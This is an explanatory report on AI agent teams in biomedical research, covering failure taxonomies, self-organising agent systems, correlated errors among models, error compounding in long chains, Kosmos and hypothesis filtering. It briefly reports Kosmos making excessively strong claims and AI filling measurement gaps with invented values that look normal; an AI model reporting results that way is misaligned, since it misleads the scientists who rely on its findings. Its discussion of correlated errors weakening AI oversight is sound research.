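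*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) points out that many common tests in these comparisons are short questions that one agent can answer alone, so they can't reliably show whether a team's structure helps. Nobody has compared one agent with a team, on equal budgets, in a drug project that lasts for months and produces thousands of pages of results.

### Where teams break down

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 records of agent teams at work into 14 kinds, grouped in three classes. The records came from seven software frameworks.

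About 44% of the failures were problems of system design, such as agents repeating finished steps, ignoring the terms of the task or continuing when they should have stopped. In the colchicine project, a toxicity agent might keep searching for side effects long after it had found the ones that matter. About 32% were misalignment between agents, such as an agent not asking what an unclear request meant or ignoring what another agent had told it. The trial-design agent could receive the warning about kidneys and enrol the patients anyway. The remaining 24% or so were verification failures, in which the agents stopped too early or checked their result badly.

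Cemri and Pan improved one software-writing team by describing its roles more clearly and adding a check against the original goal, but many failures remained. The classification is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from the literature and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and nearly two-thirds matched none of the 14 kinds.

How often a bad division of the work causes failures varies between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) examined failed runs of three systems and attributed 34% of failures in one to bad decomposition, but none in the other two. Those two had specialised jobs, repairing software and tracing faults in computer systems. A laboratory that needs the same kind of analysis every week can likewise correct a bad split once and reuse the better one, but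 it can't do this for a question it asks only once.

Checking every agent separately won't catch all of these problems. For example, all four colchicine reports could be accurate and still describe different patients. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can come from the interaction of parts that each work as designed, so somebody also has to check the whole.

### Teams that reorganise themselves

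A fixed plan is especially limiting in research, because results keep changing what is worth doing next. AutoScientists, a system from Harvard, has no central planner. Its agents share a log of every experiment, a forum and a record of the best solution so far (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, 2026).

The agents start without teams. They read the task, post ideas on the forum and criticise one another's proposals, and the last agent in the discussion writes down who will work on which idea. Within each team, analysts look for untested directions and queue experiments for other agents to run. An experiment usually means changing the champion's program, training it again and measuring the score. If a gain is small enough to be due to chance, the agents repeat the run before accepting it. Failures go on a list of dead ends that every team can read. When a team stops making progress, for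 example after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents return to the forum, where they can merge, split or abandon teams.

Gao and colleagues tested the system on 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks in imaging, drug discovery, protein engineering and single-cell analysis. Nine agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat an average of 74.4% of the human entries on public leaderboards. A single agent with the same base model and the same computing power for experiments beat 66.1%. The biggest gain was in drug discovery, where the nine agents beat 64.5% of entries and the single agent beat 46.2%. One drug-discovery task was to predict whether a molecule blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

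The two overall averages are imprecise, with standard errors of 6 and 7 percentage points. The comparison also equalized computing power for experiments, but not necessarily the amount of thinking, which Tran and Kiela controlled. A more persuasive result comes from training a small language model, where the team needed 34 experiments to reach a level that the single agent reached in 65. When both then started from one of the team's best versions, the team found seven more improvements and the single agent found none in 100 experiments.

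In another test, the agents improved an existing method for predicting how mutations affect proteins. They developed the new version on the binding of the coronavirus spike to its human receptor. Without further changes, it also raised the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.657 to 0.700 across all 217 datasets of a standard benchmark.

So a group of agents can divide a search and revise the division as results come in, without a planner. But in every task, people supplied the question and the data, and the agents could measure progress with a single number. The tests did not require the agents to recognize whether they were working on the wrong problem.

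### Joining specialists through typed outputs

Many useful biomedical agents come from different laboratories and can't easily work together because they need different software and produce different file types. In *AGENTCO-OP*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that connects them. Each agent runs in its own software container, and every handoff has a type, a fixed description of what it must contain. For example, an agent that finds active genes might have to pass on a table listing each gene's name, the size of the difference in its activity and a measure of statistical confidence. If a step fails, a reviewer agent repairs that step or its connections without changing the rest of the workflow.

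In their first case study, the question was whether fibroblasts near the node that relays the heartbeat in the developing human heart use different genes from fibroblasts elsewhere in the upper chambers. AgentCo-op received the question and the web addresses of two existing agents. It had one agent compare 576 cells near the node with 5,685 others and list the genes they used differently, then passed the list to the second agent for interpretation.

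Different developers built the two agents, and AgentCo-op joined them without redesigning either. But the question has no agreed answer to check the result against, and a typed handoff guarantees only the form of the data, so a table of the wrong genes would also pass. On six standard tests of coding, mathematics and question answering, AgentCo-op had the best score on four and cost less than other multi-agent systems. Those tests have clear answers, but they are weak evidence of how well it joins biologists' tools.

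### Many facts in one mind

A deeper objection to dividing research is that some discoveries happen only when one mind brings many facts together. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, noticed that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood. Specialists had published these facts in two groups of papers that hardly referred to each other, and nobody had connected them. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

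This example also shows how far division can go, because Swanson's link has only two steps. Computers can search for such pairs, much as the Princeton plan follows paths through a knowledge graph. The search gets much harder when an explanation needs more facts at once. A large team could examine all of the roughly 500,000 pairs among 1,000 facts, but there are more than 8 trillion groups of five, so somebody has to sense which five belong together. Each agent's summary may also leave out a fact that matters only in combination with the other four, which is the loss of information that Tran and Kiela describe.

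The usual reply is that human scientists already divide their work. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 combined a chemical change that reduces the immune system's reaction to foreign RNA, fatty particles that carry the RNA into cells, and a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein. Different groups developed these parts over decades, and researchers joined them through papers, conferences and companies. No single person could have done it all, and nobody can read the tens of millions of papers in the biomedical databases.

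That reply is strong if the parts are moderately capable systems, at the level of a human expert, but weak if they are narrow. Every specialist behind the vaccines could also think about problems outside her speciality. A chemist trying to make a molecule dissolve can notice that the mice are behaving strangely and tell someone, which a solubility model can't do. The analogy with human science therefore gives very little support to a collection made only of single-task tools.

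Some biomedical work is easy to divide because it consists of many similar pieces that don't depend on one another. Examples include screening molecules, predicting protein structures, comparing gene activity across tissues, and reading trial records, as the Virtual Biotech's agents did. Improving a drug molecule is more sequential, because each round of chemistry starts from the results of the last. A laboratory can still test a hundred variants in parallel within a round, as long as one person or agent keeps track of why earlier variants failed.

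Explaining a poorly understood process, such as how a tumour spreads, is the hardest work to divide, because researchers have to fit many kinds of evidence together. Agents can gather that evidence separately, and genetic data can rule out some bad targets without a complete theory of the disease. But Phase 2 trials test the explanation itself, so better explanations could prevent many failed trials.

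## Whether a diverse group does better than its best member

Instead of dividing a problem among many AI systems, a laboratory can give them all the same problem and combine their answers. If such a group reliably did better than its best member, enough moderately capable systems might match a far more capable one. Two mathematical results seem to support this possibility, but both require members that make different mistakes, and today's models often make the same ones.

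### Hong and Page's theorem

Hong and Page (2004) claimed in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team picked at random from a large pool of able problem solvers can beat a team of the pool's top performers. In their model, every possible solution has a value, and each solver improves a solution until it can't find a better one. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the solution.

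Suppose a chemistry project can start from any of four versions of a molecule, A, B, C and D, with binding strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Program P turns A and B into D but can't improve C. Program Q turns A into B and C into D, and program R only turns B into D. Averaged over the four starting points, P ends at 3.75, while Q and R each end at 3. Two copies of P still average 3.75, because both get stuck at C. Q and R together always reach D, so the two weaker programs beat two copies of the best one.

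The theorem makes four main assumptions. Solvers never make a solution worse. Each solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point. Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another in the pool can improve on it. Finally, one kind of solver has the highest average score. A large enough pool contains many copies of that kind, so a team of top performers consists entirely of copies and gets stuck wherever one of them would. A large enough random team almost certainly includes every kind of solver it needs and so reaches the best solution.

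This proves that a team of copies does poorly when a different solver can always make progress, but not that ten different language models will do better than ten attempts by the best one.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the arguments behind the result "fundamentally flawed". She objected that the theorem was false as stated, and that the corrected version was nearly trivial because its assumptions already ensure that the random team includes whoever it needs. Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which random teams of ten did slightly better than a team of the ten best solvers. Thompson attributed this to randomness, not diversity.

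The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation's result, since teams chosen for their variety also do well. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, repeated the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't show when. One reason to doubt the models is that they give neighbouring solutions unrelated values, so skill in one region is a poor guide to skill in another. In chemistry, similar molecules usually behave similarly, so a good chemist's experience carries over.

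Page and Hong used "diversity" to mean differences in how solvers represent a problem and try to solve it, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*. Giving agents different job titles changes this only a little. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, using groups of eight agents that voted on school mathematics problems. Groups with varied personas got 93.7% right, compared with 90.5% for groups from the same pool of models without varied personas.

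### Majority votes and correlated errors

The other result is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and makes mistakes independently of the others, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

If eleven agents each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a protein contributes to a disease, a majority (at least six) has a 92% chance of being right. By the same theorem, a majority does worse than a single agent when each agent is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the published literature is misleading, a majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time.

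Independence matters as much as accuracy. If all eleven agents always give the same answer, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent. Most real groups fall between full independence and full agreement. Their position is measured by r, the correlation between two members' errors, which ranges from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical.

Suppose each member estimates a drug's chance of success and the group takes the average. The random error in that average has a variance of r + (1 − r)/n times the variance for one member, where n is the size of the group. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) uses the same expression for models that vote. Extra members shrink the second term but can't touch the first. For independent members the variance would be 1/n, so the effective number of independent members is

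n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of agents is 1,000 divided by 300.7, or about 3.3. It would also be about 3.3 with a million agents, because it can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. The formula describes averages, so it doesn't directly predict how often a majority vote will be right.

### How similar today's models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exams. On one exam, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different architectures and came from different companies. Some of this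 overlap may come from the questions, because unrelated models can choose the same tempting wrong option, or be marked wrong for the same correct answer if the answer key has an error.

Comparisons like this have to allow for accuracy, because two very good models will often agree just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the actual figure is 91%, halfway between the 82% expected by chance and perfect overlap, their similarity is 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to account for which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes became more alike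 as capability increased. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

Two studies from 2026 calculated the effective size of groups of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two answers to a request was better. The first row of the table shows Kohli's group, and the rows below show three of Hossain and colleagues' groups.

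| Group | Error correlation | Effective members | Average accuracy of a member | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72.0% |
| 5 small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| The 5 small models with 6 leading ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy. The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time. For human annotators, the effective number of independent judges was 5.8, but the comparison is bound to favour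 people because they define the right answer.

The three leading models in the table come from three companies but count as only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was still right far more often than that of the small models, which were more independent. Independence is useful only if the members are also good. Even so, a scientist who sees all three leading models recommend the same drug target has little more evidence than if only one had. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, the difference looked statistically significant when every vote was treated as separate evidence, but not when the test allowed for shared errors.

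These questions all have set answers, while a search for new treatments begins with open-ended ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. The researchers also converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between responses from different models was between 71% and 82%.

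Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and also found the river metaphor for time, in 80.5% of the responses they collected from newer models. But they found the similarity scores hard to interpret, because two answers to the same request use much of the same vocabulary. Even pairs with different ideas passed the study's threshold for convergence 20 to 32% of the time. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody had given the same requests to people, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also made the responses more varied by changing the instructions. A laboratory that wants unusual hypotheses therefore has reason to ask for them, though finding a metaphor for time is a very different task from finding the cause of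 a disease.

### Mixing models or asking the best one again

Mixing different models looked very promising in 2024. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged open models in layers so that each layer could improve on the previous layer's answers. The mixture scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni.

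Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the benefit of combining answers comes from mixing different models. They had one of six models combine an answer from each, then combine six answers from the best model alone. The mixture scored 59.1%, and the repeated best model scored 65.7%. On its own, the best model scored 53.1% and the weakest 25.4%, and most of the models in the mixture were considerably worse than the best. Li and colleagues also built a test to suit mixtures, in which each of three models was the best at one part. The most successful mixture won by only 0.35 points.

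Weak members can make a group less accurate than its best member, even when their errors are independent. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 79% of the time.

Some evidence also supports mixing models. Yang and colleagues report that two different agents can match or exceed sixteen identical ones. However, they used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one of their main comparisons was with the average single model rather than the best. Mixing protects a laboratory against choosing the wrong model, so it is less useful once the laboratory knows which model is best for its problem.

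Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, separated the value of different answers from the value of one good answer. A model that combined answers got 46.5% of hard factual questions right without any help. With answers from three weaker models, it dropped to 41.5%. It did much better with answers from three stronger ones:

| What the combining model received | Correct |
|---|---|
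| No answers | 46.5% |
| One strong model's answer | 55.3% |
| The same answer three times | 58.7% |
| Three strong models' answers | 62.0% |

More than half of the total gain came from seeing a single good answer. Seeing three different answers added another 6.7 points, but repeating one answer added about 3.3, even though a repeated answer contains no new evidence. Kim's comparison doesn't show whether the group beat its best member.

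Other results from 2026 suggest that models have complementary knowledge but that voting rarely uses it. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), majority voting beat the strongest member in only about 10% of groups of three. A perfect selector, which always picked a member with the right answer if there was one, would have beaten the strongest member in every group. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) puts the possible gain from such a selector at 3.5 to 27.8 percentage points, depending on the test. But a perfect selector has to know the right answer, which in biology usually takes an experiment, so a diverse group is more useful to a laboratory that can test many of its suggestions.

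Replacing the vote with a jury of models doesn't solve this. The juries in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) didn't clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven sets of grading tasks.

Averaging can still work well for graded predictions. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), the average of four weaker models predicted which parts of a text attract readers' attention better than the best model did. According to *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), however, pooling helps when models are nearly equal in ability and have complementary strengths. In one test of two models with very different abilities, the weaker one helped only if it had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight. A laboratory that ranks molecules by predicted toxicity could reasonably average several good models, after checking them on molecules whose toxicity it already knows.

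### The range of topics scientists study

If most laboratories use similar models, the lack of diversity may also affect which questions they ask. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) looked for this effect in 41.3 million research papers. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six disciplines, including biology and medicine, according to Physics World. A language model identified the papers whose authors had used AI.

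The University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, reports that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.85 times as many citations. But AI adoption is associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. A plausible reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, so it draws scientists to the same well-studied problems.

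The study can't prove that AI caused the narrowing, because ambitious scientists in fashionable fields may adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing was also modest, with the range of topics falling by less than 5%. Most of the study period predates teams of AI agents. Such teams could make the narrowing worse if they all recommend the same targets, as the Virtual Biotech did when it proposed a type of cancer drug that several companies were already developing. They could also reduce it, because agents don't face the career risks that can deter scientists from studying neglected diseases.

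### Sources of real diversity

Four sources of evidence with an error correlation of 0.05 are worth about 3.5 independent ones, while 1,000 agents with an error correlation of 0.3 are worth slightly fewer. So a laboratory with a fixed budget will often gain more from a different kind of evidence than from more agents.

Training data is one source of diversity. Two models trained on the same papers will tend to repeat those papers' errors. A model trained on hospital records from another part of the world, or on companies' unpublished failures, could give different answers based on evidence the other two lack.

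New instruments can contribute facts that aren't in any model's training data. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* reports that James Evans's group there, which worked on the *Nature* study, argues for AI that expands "sensory and experimental capacity". For example, current measurements kill the cell. A sensor that follows a living cell through a treatment would address that problem, which no number of extra agents reading the existing data could do.

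Agents that are copies of one model can still use different methods, as the Virtual Lab's did when they scored their nanobodies with programs that worked in different ways. A mistake in the physics-based program's estimate of binding strength has little to do with what the protein language model learned from sequences. Similarly, inherited gene variants, animal experiments and patient records can all mislead a scientist about a drug target, but mostly for different reasons.

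Two groups using the same model can also differ in their aims. A company looks for a molecule it can patent, while a public health service might prefer a cheap old drug, so they will search different parts of the literature. A funder could pay one group to develop a hypothesis and another to refute it.

Narrow models have an advantage here over several general ones. A model of protein structures and a model of tumour images learn from different data for different purposes, and each can be very good at its own task. Small general models also make different mistakes from the leading ones, with an error correlation of only 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' tests, but mainly because they make many more. If laboratories replace their specialised models with general ones that all learned from much the same text, they may get better predictions on average but become less able to notice when those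 predictions are wrong.

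## How errors build up and how findings are checked

When models make the same mistakes, consulting more models catches few errors, and even rare errors matter in a long project. Suppose an AI system needs twenty steps to get from a question about a disease to a proposed drug. Each step depends on the one before and is right 95% of the time. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each step were right 99% of the time, the chance would be about 82%, and at 90% it would be about 12%.

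The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a new mistake at another. Real errors probably cluster, because some projects are harder than others. If steps are 99% reliable in half of all projects and 91% reliable in the other half, the average is still 95%, but about 48% of projects finish without an error. Clustering therefore makes error-free projects more common, even though correlated errors make a vote less useful.

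Checking the work along the way has a larger effect. If a check after every step catches four errors in five, and the system repairs each one it catches, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1% and the chance of an error-free project rises from 36% to 82%. If the system repairs only half of the errors it catches, the chance is 54%. Catching errors early also saves work, because if ten later steps rest on a wrong result, somebody has to redo all ten.

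### Mistakes that agents pass on

The BioPharma Dive news report *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, September 2026) describes an AI chemistry agent that made a small mistake while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect in the liver or bile ducts, and then kept going. Mukherjee worries that a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision and affects which tools the agent calls and what evidence it uses. For example, if an agent wrongly reported that a molecule was safe for the liver, a second agent might leave liver tests out of an animal study and a third might choose a dose without them, even though both did their own jobs properly.

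Chemistry agents usually write molecules as SMILES, strings of characters that stand for atoms and bonds. *ChemOrch* (2025) reports that one malformed string early in a task can pass through the later steps and ruin the chain of reasoning. It suggests that agents detect such strings and go back to the last good step. Malformed strings are at least easy to detect, because ordinary software can reject them.

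A valid string for the wrong molecule is harder to catch than an invalid one. *Crucible* (2026) sorted 9,587 failed answers from 14 models on chemistry research tasks. When the models analysed results, their most common error was to choose the wrong isomer, a molecule with the right chemical formula but with its atoms joined differently. Counting the atoms would not reveal this error.

Agents can also miss errors that need no chemistry to spot. *MolDesignBench* (2026) describes a model that worked through several steps with a permitted range whose lower limit (4.0) was above its upper limit (3.5). In *SMDD-Bench* (2026), an agent designing a drug molecule had learned by turn 18 that a pair of chemical groups failed the requirements, but it proposed the same pair again at turn 30, and the molecule failed in the same way. The agent had recorded each failure separately but never worked out that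 one of the two groups was to blame. An agent may therefore fail to fix an error even when a check works perfectly.

### Kosmos and its 200 agent runs

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the longest chains of AI research so far. The system, also called Kosmos, comes from Edison Scientific and several members of the team behind Robin. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it works for up to 12 hours. It runs many copies of a data analysis agent and a literature search agent.

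In each cycle, Kosmos carries out up to ten tasks and adds summaries of the results to a shared "world model", a structured record of the run's findings that it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run contains 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, about 200 agent runs altogether, in which the agents write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. The world model keeps the agents working towards one goal, but it can also spread errors, because a wrong summary in an early cycle can influence every later choice of task.

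At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it. To measure accuracy, Edison's researchers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Scientists judged each statement by doing their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or sources, and found 79.4% of them accurate. The counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

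| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, or interpretation of results | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The sample included only 19 synthesis statements, so the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77%. But the low figure fits the evaluators' observation that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims. Mitchener and colleagues add that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

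In a possible example from its work on type 2 diabetes, Kosmos tested whether any of twelve regulatory proteins controlled a group of five genes near a particular DNA variant, and found one link with a p-value of 0.042. If no real links existed and the twelve tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 46% of the time. Unless the reported p-value already allows for the number of tests, this is weak evidence of a link. The researchers did find support in other data for the role of one of the five genes.

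If a conclusion rests on ten statements, each with a 79.4% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, all ten are true only about 10% of the time. The mix of statements also matters. A conclusion that needs four data analyses and two facts from the literature would be fully correct about 36% of the time, and adding one interpretation lowers that to about 21%. One false statement doesn't always ruin a finding, since it may concern a side issue. But each line of discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so a scientist should expect around five to be wrong, without knowing which ones.

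Kosmos still produced results that held up. Of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present, three match findings that human scientists had already made and that Kosmos didn't look up, and four add something new. In one of the matches, Kosmos analysed the brain chemistry of cooled mice and reached almost the same measurements and the same explanation as the original researchers. It also tried to rule out a rival explanation, but the data weren't enough to do so because they showed the amount of each substance at one moment and not how fast the brain was making it.

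The best-known claim about Kosmos is that one run does six months of work. This figure comes from seven estimates by academic collaborators of how long the findings would have taken them. The estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months. Edison itself calculated 4.1 months, assuming that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis. But no scientist would read 1,500 papers to answer one question, so the number of tasks Kosmos completes isn't a very good measure of the work it saves.

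Neither estimate subtracts the time needed to check the results. A typical report has three or four lines of discovery, with 75 to 100 claims in total. At two hours per claim, a scientist would need 150 to 200 hours to check them all, or about a month of work. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that picking out the valuable discoveries takes experts a lot of time and that no automatic method can do it reliably.

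### Voting on a million small steps

On some tasks, a system can remove nearly all errors by checking every step with a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to write out the whole solution in one go had failed beyond five or six discs.

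The researchers gave each move to a new agent, which saw only the rules of a standard strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. For every move, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p at 95% and k at 3, the right answer wins 99.985% of the time. A chain of twenty such steps would succeed 99.7% of the time instead of 36%, using about 3.3 answers per step on average. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

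The full system ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that made roughly one error in 1,000 moves. On its own, the model would almost certainly have made a mistake within the first 10,000 moves. When an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, the system completed all the moves without a mistake. It also discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, which were signs that an agent's reasoning had gone wrong. This mattered because errors were not fully independent. Some moves were much more likely than others to produce wrong answers, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle.

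Voting works here because the right answer is the most likely one at every step. When most agents would give the same wrong answer, a vote is more likely to be wrong than a single agent, as Condorcet's jury theorem implies.

The system must also recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for one move of a disc, but two good explanations of why a drug failed may be worded quite differently, and someone has to decide whether they agree. Even in the puzzle, matching answers become harder to get when each agent makes more moves. If an agent made ten moves at a time with 95% reliability per move, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time, and the system would need many more answers to find matching ones. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of running the system grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

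Finally, the agents didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (finding one), and they tested only execution. Voting should work well on similar tasks, such as extracting the number of patients from each of 50,000 trial records, but finding out why a tumour spreads requires insight.

Meyerson and colleagues nonetheless present the method as an alternative to building ever larger models. They argue that it is also safer, because each agent sees very little of the problem, can do very little, and can run on a small model. This is one of the clearest arguments for limited AI, and the experiment supports it for long tasks with a known procedure. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split up this way, or would take too much computation to split.

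### Checking in mathematics and in biology

Another advantage the puzzle has over biology is that a computer can check any proposed solution with very little computation. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argues that such easy checking explains much of AI's recent success in mathematics. A system can generate a huge number of candidates, have a program score each one immediately, and keep the best, so it hardly matters how many are bad. Such systems have improved on results that had stood for decades.

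Zitnik writes that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. Cells have to grow, animals have to age, and a trial in patients takes years. Every test also requires paying for materials, equipment and staff. A single experiment rarely settles the question. A drug that slows the growth of cancer cells in a dish may still fail in a person, and one that does nothing in the dish may have been tested at the wrong dose or on the wrong cells. AI systems that learn from such tests therefore get little feedback, and it arrives late and isn't fully reliable.

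Google DeepMind, which sells AI for research, makes a similar point in *Conjecture Machines* (2026). The company argues that agents have made ideas abundant and fairly easy to produce, while testing them remains physical and slow, so in most fields testing is falling further behind. The problem partly extends to mathematics, where one of the company's researchers expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can review them unless software takes over more of the checking.

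A laboratory can catch an error only if it measures the thing itself. РБК-Україна's *Фальшиві відкриття вчених*, a Ukrainian news report on a paper in the journal *Patterns*, describes how the computational biologist Thomas Burger distinguishes two uses of AI. When AI searches thousands of molecules for a promising one, a mistake wastes some laboratory time before an experiment rules the molecule out. But if scientists use AI to fill gaps in their measurements, the invented values become part of the evidence. The AI may strengthen a faint signal or add a detail that was never there, and the data will still look normal. Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, likewise warns that such a system could convince scientists of an effect that isn't real.

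### 10,000 hypotheses and 100 experiments

If experiments are scarce, the benefit of having more ideas depends on how well a laboratory can choose among them. Suppose a team of agents produces 10,000 hypotheses about possible treatments, and 100 of them (1%) are true. An AI filter flags 80% of the true hypotheses and some of the false ones. The laboratory can run 100 experiments and picks them at random from the flagged hypotheses.

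| | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True ideas flagged | 80 | 80 |
| False ideas flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Share of flagged ideas that are true | 14% | 45% |
| True ideas among the 100 tested | about 14 | about 45 |

Because there are 99 false ideas for every true one, even a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real finds. Cutting the rate to 1% more than triples the number of true ideas that reach the laboratory.

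Producing ten times as many hypotheses would not help in this example. The filter would flag 800 true ideas and 4,950 false ones, so a random 100 of the flagged ideas would still include about 14 true ones. If only 0.5% of the extra ideas were true, testing 100 of those flagged would find about seven true ones. Missing fewer true ideas wouldn't help much either. A filter that flagged all 100 true ideas in the original set, and still flagged 5% of the false ones, would raise the share of flagged ideas that are true only from 14% to 17%.

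A stricter filter will probably miss more of the true ideas, but it can still be worth using. If the filter with 1% false alarms flagged only half of the true ideas, about a third of the ideas it flagged would be true. Generating more ideas can also help, but only if the filter ranks them reliably, so that the laboratory can test the top 100 instead of a random 100.

Experiments also produce errors. If the laboratory test detects 80% of true ideas and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, about 72% of its positive results would be real after the looser filter, and about 93% after the stricter one. A second AI filter with these error rates could do as much as the experiment, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. If both filters ran on the same base model and made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing.

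These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of AI-generated hypotheses is true. The example also gives every true idea the same value, although one cure for a common cancer would be worth thousands of minor findings. It still shows that a better model could be most useful to medicine by judging which ideas are false. A system much better at this would save more experiments than a thousand extra agents that propose new ideas.

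### Tracing sources and repeating the work

One remedy is to record where every claim came from. Zitnik wants AI to keep a record that links each experimental result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose the experiments. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents in chemistry, also calls for records of where results came from. Because an agent may convert a molecule between several file formats in a single project, the survey recommends testing whether it is still the same molecule at the end. It also recommends agents that can detect a failure, retry, switch tools or ask a person for help.

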